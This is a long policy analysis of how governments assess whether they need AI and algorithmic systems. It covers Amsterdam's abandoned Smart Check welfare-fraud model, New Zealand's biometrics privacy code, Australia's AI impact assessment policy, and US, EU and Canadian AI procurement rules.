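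The figures show that three years after the IAMA came out, agencies often skipped even a basic weighing of risks when they had no legal duty to do one. These agencies did not necessarily break the law, since many of the systems were experiments or handled internal paperwork, and the FRIA duty did not exist yet. The figures also come from the organisations themselves.

The auditors also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, since fewer rules then apply. Van Noordt (2024), presenting the audit's results, reported that agencies had put most systems in the minimal-risk category without a formal risk assessment. One organisation had classified its simple AI as minimal-risk and its advanced image and text software as limited-risk, and expected to reclassify some systems once it had assessed them properly. Its labels were provisional from the start, unlike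 those of the American agencies that downgraded systems as a deadline approached. But the effect on FRIAs would be similar, since systems outside the high-risk category don't need one.

Ministries have since been drawing up their own lists, but these don't provide a comparable count of systems with and without a risk assessment. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce was still finding out whether it used automated selection with serious effects on people, and thought it might be using one or a few such techniques. It therefore can't have assessed whether it needed them.

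The Algorithm Register may eventually provide a better count. In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), sent to parliament on July 10, two junior ministers reported that central government would register its risk selection algorithms by the end of 2026. Agencies can publish their human rights assessments there too. They may withhold details of how an algorithm selects people if fraudsters could exploit those details. The state gave the same reason for keeping SyRI's risk model secret.

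## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model tested and dropped

In November 2023 Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, after testing it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The project is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model, the code and its internal documents when they asked. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing the model and published the story in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical findings, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the text of the main article.

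### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application for irregularities and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform the caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about keeping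 vulnerable people out of debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is rough because city staff built the model alongside their other work.

### The model and its data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

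The model's label did not decide an application by itself. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, describes three further steps. One member of the enforcement staff checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had treated some groups more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The training cases also differed greatly from the normal workload, since more than half of them had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

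### Checks before the pilot

The city completed a data protection impact assessment, an IAMA (the Dutch human rights assessment) and several other reviews. Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

To test the first version for bias, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and specialists reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. The city also examined its caseworkers' record, which agencies rarely do, and found that they too made more mistakes with some groups than others.

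To compare groups, the city chose to define fairness by the share of all the people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. In one of the city's datasets, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by this definition it was biased against non-Dutch people. But 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so by another definition it was biased against the Dutch. The city argued that its own definition better reflected the burden on vulnerable groups. That seems right for an agency that aims to bother fewer innocent people.

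The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the opposite for applications that had been fine. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

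The city didn't try to correct any other bias. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did relatively worse after the change, and the city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model could, for example, treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

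### What the welfare recipients said

The Participation Council has 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates, and advises the city on welfare. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. The council's comments led the city to drop age and several other inputs, but its members still opposed the project after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that using an algorithm on all applications was "disproportionate" because only about 3% were fraudulent.

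The city's figures suggest the council had a point. Caseworkers who refer 7% of applications for investigation would refer about 110 out of 1,600, and a little over half of those, perhaps 60, would turn out to be fine. So even a perfect model, scoring all 1,600 applications, could have spared only about 60 people an unnecessary investigation during the pilot. It might also have found mistakes that caseworkers missed, but nobody knows how many there were.

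The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional ever to approve. *Citizen panel*, on the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, later described the council's contribution as "valuable input" and noted that the city had eventually discontinued the algorithm, but did not mention that the council had asked for this.

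Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### The pilot

By then the city had reason to be confident, because the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The pilot would test whether the model was free of bias and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did.

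Accounts of the pilot differ. The register entry gives its dates as April to July 2023, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The register entry fits Lighthouse's version better. It describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model flagged, while ordinary welfare staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation. Staff probably looked at every application, but only after the model had sorted it.

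The city could therefore compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier record. For little extra money, it could have made a proper comparison by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

The model failed on both questions. It flagged more applications than the old process, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation than under the old process. Neither Lighthouse's technical account nor the main article gives the number of applications flagged or the number of justified flags, although Lighthouse has published the underlying data.

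The bias had also changed direction. This table shows whom each method of screening wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap | Men; the city made no correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

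In the pilot, the model's mistakes affected the same groups as the caseworkers' mistakes. Nobody had screened the same applications without the model, so the city couldn't tell whether the model was more biased than the caseworkers.

### Why it flagged too many people

Lighthouse thinks that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more problem cases than the real workload. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Assume that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data, where about half the cases were problems. The odds are then 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of real applications are problems, those odds shrink to

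$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

which is a chance of about 9%. An applicant who scored just above the threshold would therefore have had roughly a one in eleven chance of deserving investigation. To flag only people who more likely than not had a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. The calculation treats the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate and assumes that the training cases were otherwise typical, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

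Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias was harder to fix, because nobody could explain it.

### The decision to stop

De Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team didn't think this justified scrapping it, and wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, disagreed and told the city council in late November 2023, "I have decided to stop the pilot." A few months later he told the council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

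"Enormous" is a strong word for what the pilot found. In an invented example where equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, the gap would be 22%, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. More months of data would have helped show whether the bias was real, so the team's request was reasonable on statistical grounds.

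Even so, Groot Wassink was right to refuse. The team would have collected those data from people applying for welfare, and every extra flag could lead to a demand for bank records or a visit from an investigator. The city had promised a model that was fair and better than its staff, and after four years it had evidence of neither. Groot Wassink in effect put the burden of proof on the city, as a necessity test would.

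His decision restored the old process, which had its own bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. In a spring 2024 draft of a letter to the council, the city listed its protections against bias in welfare decisions: a second person checks each decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city doesn't ask about religion or origin. The draft included no lessons from Smart Check, only a note to consider mentioning the analysis.

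### What stopped Smart Check

The written assessments did not stop Smart Check. Everyone formally responsible for reviewing the project approved it, and the group that objected had no power to block it. The bias tests did keep a worse first version from being used on real applicants, and the paperwork later allowed outsiders to check the city's work.

Reweighting had worked on past data, and only the pilot showed that the result didn't hold for new applications. But the pilot exposed real applicants to extra investigations. The city had tested the first model without consequences for anyone, and Lighthouse does not describe a similar test of the reweighted model before the pilot. Running that model in the background for three months, while caseworkers made the decisions, would have provided the missing comparison without those investigations.

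The city had also agreed on some conditions for stopping. The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, and the two pilot questions made it hard to present the result as a success. De Koning praised the city for setting out to "see if it was going to work" rather than continuing regardless. But the accounts of the project include no maximum gap between groups, no minimum improvement over caseworkers and no deadline, so the team and Groot Wassink could read the same results differently.

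A politician who had to answer for the project stopped it because of the live test. Political pressure was growing at the time, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The childcare benefits scandal was still recent, and a city without that history might well have given the team its 12 months.

### A gate that worked, or one that came too late

On the favourable reading, Amsterdam did what a public body should do. It tested the model for a few months, kept people in charge of decisions, and dropped the model when it didn't work. The city spent little compared with the projected savings. No review on paper could have predicted that the bias would reverse, so an agency that wants to know whether such a model works has to test it in practice.

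De Zwart and the Participation Council think the project should have ended much earlier. The city spent a long time testing whether the model was fair and accurate, but those tests didn't assess whether it was needed. The proportionality section of the register entry says that a more accurate model leads to fewer unnecessary investigations, and it doesn't mention any alternative. The IAMA includes a question about alternatives, but if the team found any, the public summary doesn't mention them.

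There were alternatives that did not involve scoring anyone, especially if the aim was to keep people out of debt. In the 2024 draft letter, the city planned to shorten repayment periods for debts that people had run up by accident, reduce fines and give caseworkers fewer clients so they had time to talk to them. IJmker also thought the city could have spent the money on more staff to contact people in person. The city pointed out that national law obliges municipalities to punish and limits what they can change, so some of these options may have been weaker than they sound.

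A necessity test in 2019 might still have let the project through. More than half of the investigations were finding nothing wrong, and the projected savings of €2.4 million a year were large compared with the cost of about €500,000. The stronger argument for the critics is that if the pilot had gone well, the city would have had a fair and accurate model and would probably have gone on scoring every applicant without ever comparing that with a shorter repayment period.

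Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on risk profiling by government, van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials.

In October 2023, a few weeks before it dropped Smart Check, the city executive rejected a ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary. In its reply to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), it instead agreed to have high-risk algorithms submitted to it for approval and to add a feasibility test to its rules. The approval step would make a politician responsible before a pilot rather than after it. Judging by its name, the feasibility test would assess whether an algorithm can work, a question the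 city had already spent four years on.

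## New Zealand's biometrics code and Australia's assessment tool

Amsterdam did not have to show that it needed Smart Check. New Zealand requires agencies to show need, but only for systems that recognise or analyse people by their bodies or behaviour. Australia requires its federal agencies to assess many more kinds of AI, but approval does not depend on showing need.

### Rule 1

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) is legally binding. It covers software that identifies people from biometric information such as faces, voices or ways of walking, checks a claimed identity, or infers traits such as mood or ethnicity. It took effect on November 3, 2025 for new uses and on August 3, 2026 for existing ones. Under rule 1, an agency may not collect biometric information unless it meets four conditions:

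1. **Purpose.** It has a lawful purpose connected with its own functions.
2. **Necessity.** The processing is effective, and the agency could not reasonably achieve its purpose "as effectively" by a means with less privacy risk.
3. **Safeguards.** It has put reasonable privacy safeguards in place.
4. **Proportionality.** It believes, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely impact on people.

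The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guide, *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2025), treats "for security" as too broad a purpose. It also defines effectiveness more strictly than fitness for purpose. A camera that matches faces perfectly isn't effective if its purpose is to prevent assaults and it doesn't prevent any. Agencies can use accuracy figures, research, results from similar uses elsewhere or a trial as evidence of effectiveness, and must keep checking after launch.

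The alternative can be security guards, an access card, a manual check or several measures together. It can also be a less intrusive use of biometrics, such as checking one person's claimed identity instead of searching for a match among many. An agency can't establish necessity just by showing that the technology is available or convenient.

The words "as effectively" make the test easier for agencies to pass. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code draft guide rule 1*, the test was only whether a less risky alternative could reasonably achieve the purpose. In *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 introduced to New Zealand*, the law firm Hudson Gavin Martin welcomed the change because the earlier approach could have been a significant barrier to any biometric system. Unlike in Reed's version of the test, an alternative that works slightly less well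 probably can't make the measure fail the test, although under the final guide the alternative doesn't have to produce exactly the same outcome.

Under the proportionality test, how large the benefit must be depends on who gets it. A public benefit must outweigh the privacy risk. A benefit to the people whose data the agency collects must be clear and outweigh the risk. A private benefit to the agency must outweigh the risk "to a substantial degree". An agency can't combine small benefits of different kinds to reach the threshold. It must also consider the cultural effects on Māori.

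### Whom the code binds

The code applies to businesses, charities and government agencies. It exempts health agencies when the biometric information is health information. Rule 1 applies to the intelligence services, but they are exempt from some other rules, such as the requirement to tell people about the collection.

The code's necessity test applies to the police too. The code excuses agencies from telling people about the collection where that would hinder law enforcement, but the necessity test has no such exception. In 2021 the police promised to engage with communities before deciding on live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *No live facial recognition for New Zealand police in self regulation pledge*. Their policy, set out in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2025), calls for "lawful, proportionate, and appropriate" use. The code also requires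 the use to be necessary. The British government's plans for police facial recognition don't clearly require this.

Rule 10 generally bars agencies from using biometric information to infer mood, personality or ethnicity, except for reasons such as accessibility, approved research or a serious threat to safety. A New Zealand benefits helpline therefore generally couldn't track how its callers feel, as a European one could, though it could note something a listener would notice unaided, such as a raised voice.

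### A tax helpline

New Zealand's tax department, Inland Revenue, has let callers prove their identity by voice instead of answering security questions. Biometric Update's *New Zealand tax department’s voice identification feature enrolls 1.4M users* reports that this saves about 40 seconds a call, or 15,000 hours a year. Suppose the department had to justify the service under rule 1 today.

Voice ID's purpose could be to confirm who is calling before staff discuss the caller's tax. That purpose is specific and part of the department's work. To show that voice ID is effective, the department would need evidence that it accepts the right people and rejects impostors. The 40 seconds are not evidence of that, and old accuracy tests wouldn't be enough, because software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording.

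The department would then have to consider alternatives, such as the security questions or a code sent to the caller's phone. If the aim is to confirm identity, a code might work as well without recording anybody's voice, in which case voice ID would fail the necessity test. Voice ID is more likely to pass if the aim is to confirm identity within a few seconds, because the alternatives are too slow. Requiring a specific purpose doesn't stop an agency from rewording its aim this way, because both versions are specific.

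Reasonable safeguards would probably include keeping the security questions for people who don't want to use their voice. The guide warns that consent may not be freely given when people depend on a public agency.

On proportionality, the benefit to each caller is small, because the 15,000 hours saved are spread over about 1.35 million calls, or 40 seconds each. The guide accepts small benefits when the privacy risk is low, and a one-to-one check that callers choose is at the low end of the risk range. The department could also argue that shorter calls benefit the public, since the guide counts greater efficiency at the border as a public benefit. A public agency may therefore find it easier than a shop would to justify saving time.

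Voice ID would therefore probably pass on proportionality if it passed on necessity, where the phone code is a serious rival.

### Trials before proof

An agency that can't yet show necessity may run a trial and postpone that part of the test until the trial ends. The trial can last up to six months, and the agency may extend it once, by up to six more, if the trial hasn't met its objectives. The agency must still have safeguards in place, believe on reasonable grounds that the trial is proportionate, and take reasonable steps to tell people about it.

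Allowing a trial answers the objection that nobody can prove a new tool effective before using it. But it also lets the agency use the system on real people for a year before it has to show necessity. The guide distinguishes a trial from a test in a controlled environment, which has no consequences for anyone. Amsterdam's experience suggests that agencies should run a controlled test first.

The time limit improves on the American rules, which set no maximum length for a pilot. But the code doesn't require a comparison group, so an agency could run cameras for six months, see fewer incidents and credit the cameras without knowing what extra guards would have achieved.

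### Who checks

An agency doesn't need outside approval for its proportionality assessment and doesn't have to publish it. It must tell people where to find the assessment if it has published it, or whether they can ask for it. The guide recommends a privacy impact assessment but doesn't require one.

People can complain to the Privacy Commissioner after trying to resolve the problem with the agency, and the commissioner can investigate. Under the Privacy Act, the commissioner can also order an agency to comply, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is NZ$10,000.

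Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster wants a stronger act. In *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026), he says that compliance is too low and that organisations often consider privacy only after they have bought the technology. A necessity test is supposed to reverse that order. In a survey by his office, 73% of respondents supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches and 70% supported a power to audit organisations.

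### Supermarkets and a scrapped border project

The best-documented investigation predates the code and concerns Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative. It ran live facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024 to spot people who had behaved violently or caused other serious harm. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned almost 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%, whereas only 28% of police alerts in South Wales were correct.

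In June 2025, Webster found that the trial complied with the ordinary Privacy Act. During the trial, Foodstuffs had raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% to reduce mistakes. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* reports that Webster wanted further improvements before permanent or wider use, partly because developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. The trial lasted seven months, so under the code Foodstuffs would have needed a second trial period.

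Shops have continued to adopt facial recognition. By June 2026 the hardware chain Bunnings was using it in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). Woolworths confirmed in December 2026 that it was trialling the technology in two Auckland supermarkets, after testing four suppliers' systems in a non-public part of an office. The code applied to that trial from the start.

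Mayhew (2026) reported in *Scrapped upgrade to NZ border biometric capabilities keeps racking up costs* that the government has abandoned an upgrade to its border biometric systems after spending more than $50 million. The decision should not be credited to the code without evidence that privacy played a part, since a project that expensive can fail for many other reasons. No public body is known to have dropped a system because it failed rule 1. But the full code has applied to existing systems only since August 2026, and an agency that abandons an idea at the planning stage has no duty to announce it.

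### The voluntary charter

The code doesn't cover the invented benefits office's model, because the model scores claims without using biometrics. The office would instead come under the Algorithm Charter, which government agencies have been able to sign since July 2020. Signatories make commitments on matters such as transparency, privacy and human oversight.

Stats NZ, the national statistics office, published a toolkit to help agencies keep these commitments. According to Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, an agency first answers a few screening questions, including whether the algorithm is likely to have a "material impact" on people. For example, a machine learning score that helps decide who is eligible for benefits would have such an impact. An agency that answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question should complete the full questionnaire, which is a better way to handle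 uncertainty than Canada's lowest-score rule.

Each agency can adopt all of the toolkit or only the parts it wants. The questionnaire covers how the algorithm will help achieve its objectives, and the agency's own managers decide whether to go ahead. Stats NZ warns them that completing the process doesn't make an algorithm acceptable.

*The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a review of the situation at the end of 2025, found that no agency had published an assessment in the toolkit's first two years. Agencies that had introduced AI tools had done only privacy assessments. The charter has no oversight body. The government has promised a central AI register by 2027.

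The strictness of New Zealand's rules therefore depends on the kind of data a system uses. A voice check that saves callers 40 seconds must pass a binding necessity test, but a model that selects whose benefits to investigate does not.

### What Australia requires

Australia's policy for federal agencies covers AI more generally. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets the government's rules on digital technology, published the current version in December 2025. Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency must check each new use against the policy's criteria while designing the system, and record the result. The criteria are meant to identify uses with real consequences, such as those that materially influence administrative decisions. Uses that don't meet the criteria can go ahead under existing law.

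The agency must start an impact assessment at the design stage for any use in scope. It must finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before it deploys the system. It can use the DTA's form or its own process, provided that process gives the same or a higher risk rating.

The form has twelve sections. The team describes the problem, the expected benefits and any alternatives that don't use AI, then rates the risks before safeguards, which the DTA calls "inherent" risks. The invented benefits office would thus have a place to mention its simpler application form. But the next steps depend on the risk ratings, not on whether the alternative is better:

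| Inherent risk | Assessment | Who signs off | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low | Sections 1 to 4 | Approving officer | Monitor the system |
| Medium | All 12 sections | Approving officer | Consider oversight by a board or senior executive |
| High | All 12 sections | Approving officer, with oversight by a board or senior executive | Report to the agency's accountable official, tell the DTA after deciding to deploy, and review at least every 12 months |

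The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* lets the official accountable for an AI use also assess it or approve the assessment. For example, the head of the benefits office's fraud team could be accountable for the model and also approve its assessment.

The Australian policy is stricter than Canada's in one respect. It bases the extra duties on a system's risk before safeguards, so a high-risk system needs senior oversight however well the agency plans to manage that risk.

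If the risk stays high after safeguards, the agency must explain the remaining risk to its accountable official, but the high-risk rules don't prohibit deployment, and the board or senior executive can accept the risk. The DTA learns of the system only after the agency has decided to deploy it, and cannot veto the decision.

### The December deadline

Agencies must start assessing new uses by December 15, 2026. By April 30, 2027, they must also decide which of their unassessed existing uses are in scope and apply the policy to them. The DTA encourages agencies to start earlier, but the first deadline hasn't passed, so there is no compliance record to judge. Volunteer agencies tried an earlier draft of the form between September and November 2024, and they were probably keener than most.

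From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare authorities ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which raised debts automatically by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. People had to find old payslips to disprove debts they often didn't owe. The government conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

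The new policy probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because averaging is fixed arithmetic and the policy applies to AI. The scheme was also unlawful, so the question of need would never have come up. For medium- or high-risk uses, the Australian form says only that teams "may also consider seeking legal advice". Even compulsory advice might not have stopped Robodebt, since a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the law didn't allow it, and officials went ahead anyway.

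## Procurement rules and council approval

Governments buy much of their AI instead of building it. A US senator said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from companies, and the share is probably higher in cities, which have fewer specialists, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024). So a public body often needs a contract before it can use a system, and whoever approves the contract can ask for evidence first. Most purchasing rules only require the buyer to check that the product works and the vendor is competent. Some American cities also require elected councillors to vote on whether a department may have a surveillance technology at all.

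### The stages of a purchase

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told US federal agencies how to buy AI. The memo, known as M-25-22, accompanies M-25-21, which covers high-impact AI. The table compares M-25-22 with the questions a buyer could ask about whether AI is needed.

| Stage | What a buyer could ask about need | What M-25-22 asks of agencies |
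|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | How big is the problem, and what else might solve it? | A team from several offices lists the risks and judges whether the AI is likely to be high-impact |
| Market research | How well do products without AI do? | Broad research into AI products, with realistic demonstrations where practicable |
| Tender | May a bidder propose something other than AI? | Telling bidders, where practicable, whether the use is high-impact and what documents they must supply |
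| Testing before award | Does the product beat both current practice and the best alternative? | Tests of the proposed products, as far as practicable |
| Contract terms | Can the buyer leave if the product adds too little? | Regular testing, the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and protection against dependence on one vendor |
| Renewal | Does the buyer still need the product? | Periodic evaluation of its value and criteria for retiring it, both where practicable |

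Vought wants AI that is "fit for purpose". When an agency evaluates a product independently, it must use its own data. Those data should resemble the data the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to them. The contract can't prohibit officials from sharing the results within the government.

Even with these rules, a small buyer may struggle to learn much before it signs a contract. Suppose the invented benefits office has three bidders. It knows the outcomes only of old claims that caseworkers chose to check, so it has to run new checks on the claims each bidder's model picks. It can make 1,000 checks a year, or 250 for each bidder and 250 for its own caseworkers. If one model's true rate is 24 errors per hundred checks and the caseworkers' is 20, the office should expect to find about 60 errors against 50, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The checks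 would still catch real errors, so the trial would waste little effort, but it might not show which option was best.

M-25-22 never requires an agency to show that it needs AI. The team that defines the requirements starts with the risks of the AI system "under consideration". The periodic evaluation does compare the system's effectiveness with that of others, but only after the agency has signed the contract. A benefits office might therefore discover that a simpler form works better only after paying for a model.

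An agency could still raise the question itself, because Vought strongly encourages contracts that describe the result the agency wants and leave the method to the bidders. If the office asked for fewer wrong payments instead of a fraud model, a company that redesigns forms could bid against companies that sell models. But no bidder has a reason to point out that the office could redesign the form with its own staff.

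High-impact systems still need the impact assessment in M-25-21, which compares the AI with the agency's existing process. A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, but the definition in M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". A purchasing officer who reads only the footnote could miss a system that is one of several bases for a decision. The footnote refers back to M-25-21, so the wider definition should apply.

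The purchasing rules cover tenders issued from about the end of September 2025 and any older contract that an agency renews after that date. Covering renewals is useful because older contracts could otherwise escape the rules for years. However, the two memos were meant to make buying easier. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

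### European clauses and a Canadian list

European public buyers can start from model contract clauses. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a first set in September 2023. It updated them on March 5, 2025, to match the AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other AI. Both are voluntary. A disclaimer in the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) describes the text as a working document and makes buyers fully responsible for how they use it.

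The clauses may matter more now that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, because a contract can bind a supplier to similar duties before then. But a supplier can make promises only about its product, not about whether the buyer had a better option. The clauses therefore leave the buyer to judge whether the system is needed, and the buyer has normally decided that before opening the template.

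The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticised the first set of EU model clauses in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, while the AI Act was still a draft. Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to fall under the light version of the clauses, and warned that if the Act let providers judge whether a use was high-risk, buyers could manipulate the choice between the light and full versions. The Dutch auditors later pointed to a similar incentive inside agencies. A buyer who wants to avoid this problem can use the full version for any system that affects people's benefits or liberty, whatever its official category.

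Canada's federal government checks AI suppliers in advance. Since the winter of 2018 it has kept a list of companies that may compete for its AI contracts, beginning with 74, according to its *Artificial intelligence source list*. Companies had to satisfy a panel that they were competent in AI ethics and had the staff to deliver, according to the OECD. The list has three bands, for contracts of up to $1 million, $4 million and $37.5 million. When it began, companies needed one, three or five successful AI projects respectively to qualify, the training company BrainStation reported.

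All of this is evidence about the company. It doesn't show whether a particular product will work in a particular department, or whether the department needs AI. A department that uses the list has usually already decided that it needs AI, because the companies on it sell AI.

The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* names about 250 companies. Its one connection to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is that suppliers can pledge to ask their government clients for the results. Fewer than a third have done so. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the government ignores it when awarding contracts. That is a pity, because a company could easily check that a department had done an AIA by insisting on seeing it before starting work.

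### How purchases avoid review

These rules depend on somebody running a tender. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 to find out what happens in practice. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and subsequent introductions, so large cities are overrepresented. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

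In a full tender, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the bids and the two sides negotiate a contract. One specialist showed Johnson and colleagues a purchase in which ten coworkers scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications. The researchers conclude that most AI reaches cities by other routes. They base "most" on what employees told them rather than on a count of purchases, but the routes themselves are clear enough.

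Free tools are the simplest way to bypass procurement review. An employee can start using ChatGPT without anyone signing a contract. In one city, someone used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the company behind it. Companies also give software away, as Palantir did when it donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

Small purchases need no tender either. Staff can buy a tool with a city payment card if it costs less than a set amount, and an IT director in one city said the department had little ability even to see such purchases. The threshold limits how much money a city can waste, but a tool's price has little to do with how many people it can harm. For example, if a caseworker pays $30 a month for a chatbot that summarises claims, the city spends only $360 a year, but the summaries may influence every claim the caseworker decides.

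Cities also join contracts that another government has negotiated, a practice known as piggybacking. This saves time, but the city often accepts the existing terms and can't add its own conditions on AI. If the first government never asked whether it needed the product, the city may not ask either.

AI is hardest to control when vendors add it through updates to software that a city already uses. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others couldn't do the same with office software that their whole administration runs on. M-25-22 is also weak here. It exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, and it only requires agencies to consider asking vendors for notice of new AI features. The exemption is sensible for grammar correction, but a product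 can gain a more consequential feature after the agency has bought it.

Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review outside the normal purchasing process. Such a review can cover free and cheap tools, but only if employees report what they want to use. One city ran its review through the online system that handles all its purchases, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching everything.

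### When a buyer can refuse

A reviewer needs the power to stop a purchase. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director, whom they call Rebecca, in a city that required AI reviews. When a vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", Rebecca refused the purchase because city policy did not accept that answer. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

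Rebecca refused because evidence was missing, which is how a fitness-for-purpose test should work. None of the cases in the study depended on whether the city needed AI. Employees most readily mentioned price as a reason for refusing.

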